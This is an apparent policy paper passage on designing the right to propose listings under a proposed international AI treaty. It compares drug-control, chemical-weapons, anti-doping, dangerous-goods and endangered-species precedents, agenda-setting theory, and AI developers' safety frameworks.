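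At the start of the 1990s, WHO had a new programme on substance abuse and assigned six staff to strengthen its work in the field. Some governments, particularly the United States, disliked the programme's findings on cocaine and cannabis. By 2014 only one of the six posts remained, and WHO shared the person in it with another programme. The Expert Committee is supposed to meet at least every second year, but a lack of money forced it to postpone its meetings for six years. Some governments criticised WHO for the delay, apparently unaware of its financial problems.

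WHO kept its legal right to propose drugs throughout this period. But proposals require staff, meetings and evidence, so governments can make such a right nearly useless without amending the treaty.

The MIRI draft is especially vulnerable to this problem because initially only two governments would pay the regular budget, the two with the most to lose from stricter limits. The first draft spreads the cost among all parties on a scale based on the UN's. That makes it harder for one government to use its contribution as a threat, although the council would still set a floor and a ceiling for contributions.

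The Director-General's term raises a similar concern. Both drafts set it at four years, renewable once, and let the council end it early. A Director-General who hoped for a second term would have a reason to avoid proposals that council members disliked. A single, longer term would reduce that pressure, particularly if the council could dismiss the Director-General only for misconduct.

### Ketamine and the widening of mandates

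The opposite worry is that an international body with staff and a public platform will go beyond the role governments gave it. INCB's campaign on ketamine is the best example in the paper. Evaluating such drugs was WHO's job, but INCB used its report for 2004 to urge governments to consider starting the listing process for ketamine, and wrote to WHO about the drug the following year.

After WHO's experts declined to recommend a listing in 2006, INCB continued to press governments to control ketamine under their own laws, and the Commission passed resolutions encouraging them to do so. A 2012 WHO review document said that a form of international control had emerged in practice without any scientific assessment, and that INCB had "no mandate at all" to bring this about.

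In a second case, WHO's experts concluded that governments should loosen controls on dronabinol, an anti-nausea drug that is a form of THC, the main active ingredient in cannabis. Antonio Maria Costa, then UNODC's executive director, asked WHO to reconsider. UNODC had no formal power to propose or block a change, but his request was enough to keep the recommendation from reaching the Commission.

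These cases could count against giving a secretariat more power, but they also show that a body can exert influence without the right to propose. INCB argued for ketamine controls in reports and letters, where it didn't have to satisfy the treaty's criteria. In one report it claimed, without citing a source, that ketamine was the substance most often used to commit crimes. If INCB had been able to file a formal proposal, WHO would have assessed its evidence and the Commission could have acted on the result. A right of initiative may therefore make a secretariat's influence easier to examine.

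An AI secretariat would still have an incentive to widen its work, because each new restriction would give it more to inspect. Under the first draft, it could propose changes to the definition of restricted research, which already covers almost any improvement in how developers train frontier models. The MIRI draft is narrower and exempts research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, if that research does not advance general capabilities toward superintelligence. Both drafts require a formal amendment to change an article's basic purpose, and the council would presumably have to judge when a new definition did that.

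### Separating the proposer from the evaluator

Even a secretariat that stays within its mandate can lose its reputation for neutrality. Russia criticised the OPCW's secretariat over the Novichok listing even though the Director-General had only evaluated the proposals. If the Director-General had also written the joint proposal, the finding that part of Russia's rival proposal failed the criteria would have looked self-interested. A secretariat also needs governments to trust its inspectors, and a government might be less willing to cooperate with them after a dispute with the Director-General over a listing.

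Both superintelligence drafts combine these roles. The same agency would test models, use the results to propose new limits, and help verify that governments complied. It would have a separate division for technical reviews, but the division would answer to the Director-General, who could disband it.

Separate units would need more protection than that. The council could appoint the head of the evaluation unit directly, give the unit its own budget and let it publish findings that contradict the Director-General. Or an outside committee could do the evaluation. Either arrangement would work with an emergency power, because the Director-General could act first and the evaluators could then check the evidence during the 30 days. Neither draft requires an independent assessment before the council votes.

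Automatic expiry is the other main safeguard. It limits the harm from a mistaken change and means that the Director-General must win support to keep the change in place. At the 2024 drug meeting, a speaker said that emergency drug controls in the United States must be temporary because the courts require fairness and due process. The same reasoning applies to changes made by an unelected secretariat.

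But expiry can also end a sound restriction when governments are deadlocked, and a developer could then resume a dangerous training run. Neither draft prohibits a Director-General from reissuing the same change on the 31st day. A treaty could allow one renewal if the independent evaluators found that the danger remained, and require a council vote for anything longer.

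## The case for letting AI developers and other private bodies propose

An AI secretariat would get much of its information from the companies that train the models, so a treaty could let those companies themselves propose capabilities for the control list.

The main argument for letting private bodies propose AI capabilities is that a developer tests a model before anyone else can. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests. No government could have filed a proposal about Astra that early without OpenAI's help.

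Developers can also test more thoroughly than most outsiders. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, evaluators use a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request and give it the best available settings and tools. Someone testing the public version would run into refusals and might underestimate what the model can do.

AI developers also have practice describing capabilities. Under OpenAI's framework, a model's hacking ability is critical if, for example, the model can use tools to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. Treaty drafters could start from wording like this, but they would have to define "hardened".

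A careful developer may even want a capability listed, because that would bind its rivals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company therefore recommends safety measures for the whole industry that it does not promise to follow alone. A treaty could solve that problem, though a company might also propose a listing just to hold back a competitor.

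### The anti-doping list that governments adopt by silence

The best precedent is the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), a private foundation that publishes the Prohibited List of drugs and methods that athletes may not use. UNESCO's 2005 convention against doping, a treaty between governments, includes that list as an annex.

Article 34 of the convention gives WADA a full right to propose amendments to the annex. When WADA changes its list, it may inform UNESCO's Director-General, who must then send the change to all parties as a proposed amendment.

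Parties have 45 days from the Director-General's notification to object, and the amendment passes unless two-thirds of them do. In a treaty with 186 parties, like the Stockholm Convention, 124 governments would have to object to block an amendment. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a single objection sends a change to the full Conference.

An approved amendment takes effect 45 days after the Director-General notifies the parties of the approval, so the whole process can take about three months. A party that gives notice in time can opt out and stay bound by the old list.

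Article 34 does not give governments the same power to propose a drug. A government could presumably use the convention's ordinary amendment procedure, but half of the parties would have to consent before the Conference considered its proposal, and the amendment would then need ratification. Persuading WADA would be much easier. WADA also writes the standards for medical exemptions, which form a second annex and change in the same way, so one private body drafts both the ban and the exceptions to it.

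Governments probably accept this because WADA is less private in practice than in law. They fund part of its budget, and it sells no drugs. Sports bodies also apply its list under their own rules, so an athlete whose government opts out can still fail a drug test.

### Industry proposals on dangerous goods

Private bodies have a smaller role in the UN sub-committee on the transport of dangerous goods, which covers products such as gas cylinders and batteries. The sub-committee's Model Regulations are only recommendations, but international sea and air transport rules build on them. According to a US transport department page archived in 2008, *The United Nations Transport of Dangerous Goods Sub-Committee*, the sub-committee had 27 voting countries, and non-governmental organisations were observers.

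Industry associations with consultative status may submit proposals, but only governments vote on them. The associations may do this under UN committee practice rather than a treaty, so it is a weaker legal precedent than WADA's. The sub-committee decides which associations to admit. A United Nations report from the late 1990s records that the sub-committee accepted the Compressed Gas Association and the European Cylinder Makers Association. At the first of four meetings to prepare the 2021 edition of the regulations, 32 non-governmental organisations attended, along with experts from 19 countries.

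The arrangement lets governments use what manufacturers know without giving manufacturers a vote. But manufacturers have a reason to propose new entries in the transport rules, which usually tell a company how to pack and label its product and so make the product easier to ship. AI developers would lack that reason, because a capability listing would make their models harder to sell. Manufacturers' willingness to submit proposals on batteries is therefore weak evidence that AI developers would propose limits on themselves.

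### Petitions under US drug law

Section 811(a) of the US drug control statute lets the Attorney General start scheduling proceedings on his own initiative, at the health secretary's request, or "on the petition of any interested party". The Attorney General has delegated this power to the head of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), as a federal appeals court noted in *Sisley v. USDEA* (2021). According to DEA's *The Controlled Substances Act*, interested parties include drug manufacturers, medical societies, public interest groups and individual citizens.

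*Initiation of proceedings for rulemaking*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), sets out the procedure. A petitioner must supply the text of the proposed rule, the grounds for it, and a summary of any relevant scientific evidence the petitioner knows of. The DEA's head may refuse to accept an incomplete or unclear petition, but must explain why. The head may also accept a petition for filing and later deny it because the grounds are too weak to justify proceedings. The only deadline for either decision is "a reasonable period of time".

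Even if he favours the petition, he must first ask the health secretary for a scientific and medical evaluation. If the secretary recommends against controlling the drug, he cannot control it. The secretary can therefore block control of a drug, much as WHO can under the 1961 drug convention.

Petitioners can also ask the DEA to remove a drug from the schedules or move it to a less strict one. Manufacturers have an obvious reason to do this, and AI developers would too. A treaty could limit private petitions to additions, but outsiders would then have no way to challenge an outdated capability listing.

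### Three designs for an AI treaty

The precedents give private bodies very different amounts of power.

| Design | Precedent | What the private body does | What governments or officials do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adoption unless states object | UNESCO anti-doping convention | Changes its own list and sends the change to UNESCO | Must process it; two-thirds of parties can reject it |
| Submission without a vote | UN dangerous-goods sub-committee | Submits a proposal | Discuss it and vote |
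| Petition | US drug law | Asks officials to start proceedings | May refuse; if they proceed, they need a scientific evaluation |

Giving AI developers WADA's power would be risky, because an association of developers that wrote the capability list would be like a group of drug companies writing the Prohibited List. Governments could give the job to an independent foundation instead, but one with no models of its own would lack the early knowledge that is the main reason for involving companies.

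Opt-outs would also do more damage than they do in sport, where federations still test athletes from countries that have opted out. If the United States opted out of a capability listing, American developers could ignore it, and no equivalent body would test them.

Letting developers submit proposals without giving them a vote avoids most of these problems. A developer could submit a draft entry and its test results to a review committee, which would have to discuss them, but governments would still decide. Governments would have to spend some time on this and might have to respond publicly to a warning they would rather ignore. This arrangement is easier for governments to accept because they can reject any proposal, but for the same reason it is least useful when they don't want to hear about a danger.

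### The lists developers write for themselves

Developers already keep something like control lists for their own models in their safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research group. Most of these lists consist of capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI testing nonprofit METR, describes these as levels at which an AI capability would pose severe risk and require new protections.

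GovAI adds that the frameworks were a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the EU. Developers have thus influenced binding rules without a formal right to propose them.

The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy, OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's April 2026 *Frontier Safety Framework*. "Research only" means OpenAI studies the risk but has not set thresholds for it.

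| Capability or risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological threats | No | Research only | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation or persuasion | No | Removed in 2025 | Added in 2025 |
| Models escaping human control | Yes | Research only | Yes, at a lower level of severity |

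Only chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research have thresholds in all three documents. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although the company says the policy covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and that other policies deal with other concerns.

One disagreement is over manipulation. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines "severe" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked capabilities in April 2025 because it did not fit these criteria, and argued that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole.

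Five months later, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation". According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the company was concerned about people misusing models to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations. The two companies may have agreed on much of the evidence but set different standards for what belongs on a list.

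OpenAI has since returned to the subject. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has headings for harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) says the framework is meant to explain how the company's practices align with legal requirements, including California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The law is therefore the most likely reason that manipulation reappeared.

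OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons also qualifies the claim that developers know their models best. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to its research list partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. A developer can see what its model writes about a bomb design, but may need a government to tell it whether the design would work.

### Who can change those lists

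At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and the board may reverse the decision. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company's framework would change again as models improved.

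Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year and sends updates to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies", which it does not name. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new governance section thin. All three companies draw on outside expertise, but none of their documents gives an outsider the right to file a proposal.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows why a company's own wording might not suit a treaty. Anthropic added the threshold in October 2024 because AI that speeds up AI development could outpace the company's ability to evaluate the risks. In the July 2026 version, one way to cross the threshold is for AI to double the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain.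 At double the rate, a year would bring two years' progress, or an 81-fold gain.

Anthropic revised this seemingly precise definition in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July version, a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly speed up research but only enough to offset a slowdown from other causes. The company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The changes may well be improvements, but they also affect when the company's own stricter commitments apply. A developer could reasonably draft a treaty entry, but governments would need to control its final wording and any later revisions.

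### Why a duty to report is different from a right to propose

The EU AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models that have "high-impact capabilities", the Act's condition for systemic risk. Under Article 52(1), this duty falls on the provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This is ten times the level above which the two draft superintelligence treaties would ban new training runs.

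The provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. A company planning a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations would know in advance that it would cross the threshold, so it might have to report before training finished.

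A developer with only a right to propose could stay silent without breaking any rule. Under Article 52(1), by contrast, a provider that fails to notify the Commission breaks the law, and the Commission can still designate the model if it finds out.

But the duty applies to a particular model under existing rules. It doesn't allow a developer to propose that the EU control a new kind of capability. Suppose a company found that a small model was unexpectedly good at disabling power grids. Article 52(1) might not require the company to report anything, because training the model took too little computing power to trigger the presumption. With a right to propose, the company could ask governments to control that ability in every model.

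The Act does let providers start one kind of process, but only to avoid or end a designation. When a provider notifies the Commission, it may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. A provider whose model the Commission has designated may later ask for a reassessment. The Commission can reject the argument or keep the designation.

An international treaty could combine a duty to report with a right to submit proposals. The duty would matter more because it would apply even to developers that did not want to draw attention to their models. Officials would still depend on honest test results, and at least one recipient of the reports would need the power to act on them.

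### Whether evaluators and civil-society groups should have the same right

If developers were the only private bodies allowed to propose additions, the companies with the most to lose would decide which private warnings governments had to consider. US drug law avoids this by letting any interested party petition. But opening the process to everyone may not be enough, because companies can pay people to follow technical meetings for years and few charities can afford to. Most of the organisations listed in a United Nations report on the dangerous-goods sub-committee are trade associations, and the participants include the aerosol, cosmetics and battery industries.

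Independent evaluators, such as METR, have the strongest claim to equal treatment. They can sometimes test models before release, and they have no models to sell. But they usually need a developer's permission to see the evidence.

Anthropic's rules for external reviewers show how this can work. The company must obtain an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model past the automated AI research threshold and the public version omits information important for judging the risk. Reviewers see almost everything, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may criticise the company and recommend ways to reduce risks, but may not reveal confidential information.

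A reviewer could therefore know about a dangerous capability but be unable to support a public proposal with evidence. A right of initiative would be useful to evaluators only if the treaty let them file confidentially and overrode any contract that forbade it. The treaty would also need rules on independence. Anthropic excludes reviewing organisations with a financial interest in the company, and says that reviewers should not depend entirely on it and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success. A treaty could apply the same tests to evaluators who submit proposals.

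Civil-society groups usually know less than developers about unreleased models, but they may notice harm that developers miss, such as a new kind of fraud in a country where a developer has no staff. A petition would suit these groups because they could base it on published evidence, without access to the model. Officials could receive too many petitions, especially now that anyone can use AI to write a plausible one in minutes. Requiring a draft entry, a proposed test and supporting evidence would help them reject weak petitions quickly. Officials should also have to answer by a fixed date and give reasons, because a deadline of a "reasonable period" could let them delay politically awkward answers for a very long time.

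There is a good argument for letting accredited evaluators submit proposals that the review committee would have to discuss, while developers and civil-society groups could only petition. Developers could still give their evidence to an evaluator or a government, though they might consider the arrangement unfair. The harder problem is that a developer might deny access to its next model to an evaluator that had proposed a listing against its wishes. The treaty would have to guarantee that access. Otherwise, evaluators would have the same reason to stay silent as a secretariat that depends on governments for its budget.

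## Does it matter who proposes? Evidence on what gets listed and how fast

All five positions assume that the choice of proposer changes what ends up on the list. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models when that choice should affect the outcome, using local spending such as a school budget. An official makes one proposal, which voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level already set by law. Voters therefore choose between the proposal and the fallback, even if they would all prefer something else, so an official who wants a large budget can get more than most voters want.

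### A worked example

The same reasoning works for a control list. Strictness can range from 0 (no control, the present state) to 10. Each government has a preferred level and likes a result less the further it is from that level. The median voter is the government in the middle when all are ordered by preferred level. If that government prefers a proposal to the present state, so does a majority.

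Suppose the median voter wants 4 and the proposer wants 7. The status quo is four steps from what the median voter wants, so the voter will accept anything below 8. The proposer asks for 7 and gets it.

If governments can amend the proposal, one of them can suggest a level of 4, which beats any other level in a majority vote. The proposer put the subject on the agenda but no longer controls the result.

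A two-thirds requirement also limits the proposer, because the decisive vote then belongs to a more reluctant government. If that government wants 2.5, no proposal of 5 or more passes.

| Rule | Decisive government wants | What can pass | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept or reject, simple majority | 4 | Anything below 8 | 7 |
| Amendments allowed, simple majority | 4 | 4 beats every alternative | 4 |
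| Accept or reject, two-thirds majority | 2.5 | Anything below 5 | Just under 5 |

The fallback, here the present level of control, matters as much as the voting rule. If it were 2 instead of 0, the median voter would accept only proposals below 6, so the proposer could no longer get 7. Romer and Rosenthal's main result is that the proposer has more power when the fallback is worse for the median voter.

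Before 1987, an Oregon school district whose voters rejected its budget proposal often fell back to little or no local funding. From 1987 to 1990, it could at least keep the previous year's budget. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this change sharply limited districts' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

Governments that join a treaty can often still fall back on national law. A country with a drug problem, for example, can ban the drug at home whatever the other parties decide. A national ban gives much less protection against an AI system that can attack from abroad. Because this fallback is weaker, an AI body with an accept-or-reject power could have more leverage than its equivalent in drug control.

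The model covers only a single vote, but treaty bodies can consider a subject again the next year. It also assumes that the proposer knows what every voter wants and that voters decide independently, but governments often vote in blocs.

### Who sets the agenda under the drug conventions

The 1961 drug convention, with its accept-or-reject rule and simple majority, is close to the first row of the table. But WHO sets the agenda, even when a government files the proposal. The government can ask for one schedule, WHO can recommend another or none, and the Commission votes on WHO's recommendation.

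WHO is also an unusual agenda setter because it has no obvious reason to want the strictest result. It chooses among a few schedules and sometimes recommends looser controls.

Under the 1971 convention, the Commission may choose a different schedule from the one WHO recommends, so the proposer has less control over the content. Listings also need a two-thirds majority, so 18 governments can block one by voting against it or abstaining. In the example, governments could amend the proposal from 7 to 4, and the reluctant government, which wants 2.5, would still prefer 4 to no control.

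The Stockholm Conference used a similar freedom when it chose a milder list for PFOS than Sweden had requested.

### When nobody files a proposal

Agenda-setting theory starts from an existing proposal, but the right of initiative also affects whether anyone makes one. Where any of nearly 200 parties may propose a listing, it goes unproposed only if no single party has the information, means and will to propose it.

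Suppose that each of 186 parties independently had a 2% chance of having all three, and so of filing a proposal. The chance that nobody would file is 0.98¹⁸⁶, or about 2%. With two parties, it is 0.98², or about 96%. Each of the two would need about an 85% chance of filing to bring that down to 2%.

Real governments are not independent in this way, so the calculation overstates the protection that a large membership gives. Before 2018, for example, the same lack of public evidence kept nearly all of them from proposing Novichoks for listing.

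Still, the right to propose matters far more in a small agreement. If the United States and China made an AI treaty and only those two could propose listings, each might prefer to say nothing about its own developers and might lack evidence about the other's. Giving an expert body the right to propose could then provide the only proposer that doesn't host a leading AI company, whereas in a treaty with 186 parties it would add one more proposer to a long list.

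### How long threatened species wait

The best-known evidence on delay comes from CITES, where any party may propose a species. *Long delays in banning trade in threatened species* (Frank and Wilcove, 2019) compared CITES with the Red List, a catalogue of extinction risk that scientists compile for the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). It covered 958 species that the Red List describes as endangered by international trade.

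UChicago News' *Hundreds of species at risk due to slow policy process* gives the main results:

- 28% of the species had no CITES protection.
- 62% had waited up to 19 years for protection, or were still waiting after as long as 24 years.
- 36% had CITES protection before they appeared on the Red List.

The waiting times are maximums, so they don't show how long a typical species waited. The pattern was the same for the most threatened species, which suggests that governments were not simply dealing with the urgent cases first.

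In more than a third of cases, CITES acted before IUCN, which doesn't fit the usual picture of scientists warning and governments lagging behind. The governments may have had information that IUCN lacked, or IUCN may have been short of staff.

In *Criteria for CITES species protection*, Challender, Hoffmann and colleagues (2019) objected to how the study counted delay. Several of them worked for IUCN and one for the CITES secretariat. The study treated 271 unprotected species as a backlog that the parties should clear. But the Red List measures extinction risk, while CITES has its own biological and trade criteria. A species that is close to extinction mainly because farmers are clearing its forest may not qualify for a CITES listing if it is traded only in small amounts. Some of the 271 may therefore be unlisted for good reason.

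*Criteria for CITES species protection—Response* (Wilcove and Frank, 2019) accepts that the Red List and CITES use different criteria but defends a "near-automatic pathway" from the Red List to a CITES proposal. CITES would still apply its own criteria afterwards. This would come close to giving IUCN's scientists a right of initiative. A party would formally file each proposal, but the scientists' findings would normally lead to one.

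Challender and other colleagues published a second critique in 2021. Frank and Wilcove (2022) replied in *Challender et al. (2021) misinterpret the recommendations regarding an IUCN-CITES interface* that both the parties and the CITES secretariat should use Red List data to propose species. They called the CITES criteria opaque because the criteria mix science with the interests of different groups. They also pointed out that the treaty's Appendix I covers threatened species that "are or may be affected by trade", so trade doesn't have to be the main threat. This is a good answer on Appendix I, but it doesn't show that all 271 species qualify.

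The figures also predate the CITES conferences of 2019, 2022 and 2025. Listings since then would reduce the unprotected share, while new Red List assessments could increase it.

Even with perfect data, the study could not isolate the effect of the proposal rule, because the same rule applied to all 958 species. It also counts a species as unprotected whether no party proposed it, the parties voted it down, or it never met the criteria. A better test would compare similar species under different proposal rules, or the same treaty before and after its rule changed. The study shows that letting every party propose species doesn't ensure quick protection, but it can't show whether a different proposer would have been faster.

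### Drug proposals from 2015 to 2026

The drug conventions allow a closer comparison, because governments, WHO and INCB all file proposals and the same Commission decides on them. The table covers proposed additions at eight of the Commission's 12 regular sessions from 2015 to 2026. It leaves out 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2022, so the totals are minimums.

It isn't always clear who started a case. For example, UNODC's *Seven substances scheduled at the 59th session* (2016) identifies the body whose recommendations the Commission followed, but not who first proposed each substance. Some substances in the WHO column may have begun with a government's notification.

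| Session | WHO | INCB | Governments | Main records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 9 listed, 2 refused | None | UK: 1 listed; China: 1 postponed | Commission on Narcotic Drugs |
| 2016 | 7 listed | None | None | UNODC |
| 2017 | 10 listed | None | United States: 2 listed | UNODC; CND Blog |
| March 2020 | 12 listed | 1 listed | None | WHO; CND Blog |
| 2023 | 7 listed | None | None | UNODC |
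| 2024 | 5 listed | 16 listed | United States: 2 listed | INCB; CND Blog |
| 2025 | 6 listed | None | None | WHO |
| 2026 | 3 listed | None | None | WHO |
| Total | 59 listed, 2 refused | 17 listed | 5 listed, 1 postponed | |

The Commission listed 81 of the 84 substances. It listed a slightly smaller share of governments' proposals than of the expert bodies', but with only six substances the difference means very little.

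The expert body's advice predicts the result better than who made the proposal. WHO or INCB supported all five of the government proposals that succeeded. WHO opposed the sixth, on ketamine, and the Commission postponed it. Bolivia's request on coca leaf, which is not in the table because it sought looser controls, also failed after WHO advised against a change.

WHO's success rate is high partly because it recommends only some of the substances it reviews. In October 2020 its Expert Committee reviewed 11 substances and recommended listing eight, according to UNODC (2020). The other three never reached a vote, so they don't count as failures. Most of the substances WHO recommends are also easy to ban, because they have no accepted medical use and few legitimate producers.

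In 2015 WHO recommended the strictest schedule of the 1971 convention for GBL and 1,4-butanediol, which the body converts into the drug GHB. WHO considered the risk of abuse especially serious. But both chemicals are important in industry, and several governments said that nothing equivalent could replace them and that controls would do unacceptable harm to car and electronics manufacturers. Governments refused both listings by consensus (UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, 2015). They could have chosen a milder schedule but chose not to list either chemical. An AI capability with many commercial uses could meet the same resistance, whoever proposed it.

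The UK filed the proposal to list mephedrone, and the Commission adopted it by 47 votes to none, with one abstention. But mephedrone might well have reached the same vote without the UK's filing. WHO's representative told the meeting that the review also rested on reports of secret manufacture and serious health risks, and WHO can act on such reports alone.

### What determined the speed

The records on speed are less complete, but they don't show that expert bodies are consistently faster. In late 2016 the United States asked for controls on two chemicals used to make fentanyl. The UN sent the request to governments and INCB on 25 October, and the Commission acted less than five months later, in March 2017. The UK waited almost 14 months for a decision on mephedrone.

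Much of that difference comes from the calendar, because the Commission usually votes on new substances once a year, in March. The UK filed on 23 January 2014, which left WHO too little time to finish a review before that year's session. Filing in the autumn would have shortened the wait if WHO's experts had met in time.

INCB proposed listing MAPA, a substitute for two listed amphetamine precursors, well after the first warning. Incidents involving MAPA began in 2017 and seizures rose from 2018, according to CND Blog's *Item 5 implementation of the international drug control treaties continued* (2020). The Commission listed it in March 2020. INCB may have needed those years to establish that traffickers were using MAPA widely enough to justify listing it.

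Some delay comes after the vote and has nothing to do with the proposer. The Commission added HHC, a cannabinoid, and carisoprodol, a muscle relaxant, to the 1971 schedules in March 2025. *New Substances 2025* (2025), from the EU's drugs agency (EUDA), reports that the UN notified parties on 9 June and that the change took effect on 6 December. The nine months between vote and effect were longer than the two American chemicals took to get from circulation to vote.

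The number of substances experts can assess also limits how many get listed. By December 2014 governments had reported more than 540 new psychoactive substances to UNODC, and three months later the Commission added ten substances to the schedules. Delegates agreed that reviewing all the reported substances at once was not feasible and probably not necessary. Giving more bodies the right to propose would not have helped much unless WHO also got more staff to evaluate the proposals.

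### The cannabis votes of December 2020

The cannabis votes are the clearest recent test of the accept-or-reject rule. WHO began its review in December 2016, according to FAAAT, a drug policy group. At the time, the 1961 convention listed cannabis and its resin in both Schedule I and Schedule IV, which is for drugs that are especially harmful and have little or no medical use. WHO's experts concluded that cannabis was less harmful than other Schedule IV drugs, such as heroin, and that some cannabis preparations had medical uses. They wanted to remove it from Schedule IV and keep it in Schedule I.

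WHO made eight recommendations on cannabis and related substances. Governments on the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs postponed the vote twice because, according to UNODC's *Press Statement* (2020), they wanted more time to clarify the consequences and WHO's reasoning. The Commission voted on 2 December 2020, exactly four years after the review began. Its *Implementation of the international drug control treaties* (2020) gives the results.

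| WHO recommendation | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove cannabis and resin from Schedule IV | 27 | 25 | 1 | Adopted |
| Add dronabinol, a form of THC, to Schedule I of the 1961 convention | 23 | 28 | 2 | Rejected |
| Remove cannabis extracts and tinctures from Schedule I | 24 | 27 | 2 | Rejected |
| Exempt cannabidiol preparations with at most 0.2% THC | 6 | 43 | 4 | Rejected |
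| Add certain THC medicines to Schedule III | No count | No count | No count | Rejected by consensus |
| Three further changes to the listing of THC | No vote | No vote | No vote | Not considered |

The one successful proposal passed by 27 votes to 25, so one government changing sides would have produced a tie. Under the 1971 convention's requirement of 36 votes, the proposal would have fallen nine votes short.

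The voters were also not independent of one another. Eleven of the 27 votes in favour came from EU member states, which normally follow a joint position in the Commission. Of the EU members with a vote, only Hungary opposed the change. The European Commission wrote in December 2025 that member states had followed the agreed positions with "one single exception" (almost certainly Hungary's vote), which it had taken to the Court of Justice.

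WHO had much less control over the result than the proposer in the model, who knows exactly what voters will accept. It lost three of the four counted votes. WHO had also tied several recommendations together so that the same substance wouldn't end up under two treaties, so when governments voted against moving dronabinol to the 1961 convention, four of the other seven recommendations failed as a result.

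The vote on cannabidiol, a non-psychoactive compound that treats some severe forms of childhood epilepsy, shows another effect of the rule. One approved medicine contained no more than 0.15% THC, but WHO suggested a limit of 0.2% because some countries might find it difficult to measure THC that accurately. A government that supported the medicine but wanted a different limit or wording could not amend the proposal. How many of the 43 opponents were in that position is not clear from the vote count.

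The outcome somewhat supports letting experts propose changes. Twenty-five governments opposed even the recommendation that passed, and no government had to propose loosening cannabis controls itself. But any party could have done so, so we can't conclude from the vote that the subject would have stayed off the agenda without WHO.

### China's ketamine proposal

On 8 March 2014 China asked for ketamine to go on Schedule I, the strictest schedule of the 1971 convention, although WHO's expert committee had already advised against controls twice. The committee reviewed the drug again in June and gave the same advice, citing ketamine's importance as an anaesthetic. It added that countries with serious abuse problems could introduce their own controls.

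Governments then disagreed about whether they could vote on the proposal. Some delegates thought that WHO's authority on medical and scientific matters meant they could not. Jelsma agreed in UNGASS on Drugs' *CND decision to schedule ketamine would undermine WHO treaty mandate*, arguing that WHO's advice made China's proposal invalid under the treaty. Others replied that the Commission could still list the drug on wider grounds.

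The UN's lawyers sided with the second group. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs' *Legal Opinion from the Office of Legal Affairs* (2015) advised that the Commission could list a drug against WHO's recommendation if it considered all the relevant factors. The lawyers acknowledged that the UN's own 1976 commentary on the convention took the opposite view, that the Commission has no authority to control a substance once WHO finds it lacks the dangerous properties the treaty describes. They stressed that their reading was not definitive and that the Commission could vote on its own powers.

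On 4 March 2015, nine days before the Commission was due to consider its request, China changed the request to Schedule IV, the mildest schedule. CND Blog's *CND intersessional Friday 6th March 2015* (2015) records China's explanation that this would limit abuse and trafficking while recognising the drug's medical value. This is the kind of concession to expect from a proposer short of votes. But the concession could not win over a government that wanted no international control of ketamine, just as a government that prefers 0 in the worked example rejects every proposal, however mild.

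At the meeting, China itself suggested postponing the decision because several states had reservations. The Commission agreed by consensus and asked WHO and others for more information, so it never tested the lawyers' reading of the treaty. The lawyers had cited times in the 1980s when the Commission refused to list drugs that WHO had recommended listing, but none when it had listed a drug against WHO's advice. When Spain proposed several substances in 1997, the Commission adopted WHO's alternative recommendations on two of them, and there is no record that it acted on the ones WHO opposed.

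The American Veterinary Medical Association's *WHO recommends not restricting ketamine* reports that WHO's committee later again advised against controlling ketamine. The drug is still not on the international schedules. In March 2016 Thailand told the Commission that it still supported China's proposal, but it had already controlled ketamine at home.

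## Who would learn of a dangerous AI capability first, and would they report it?

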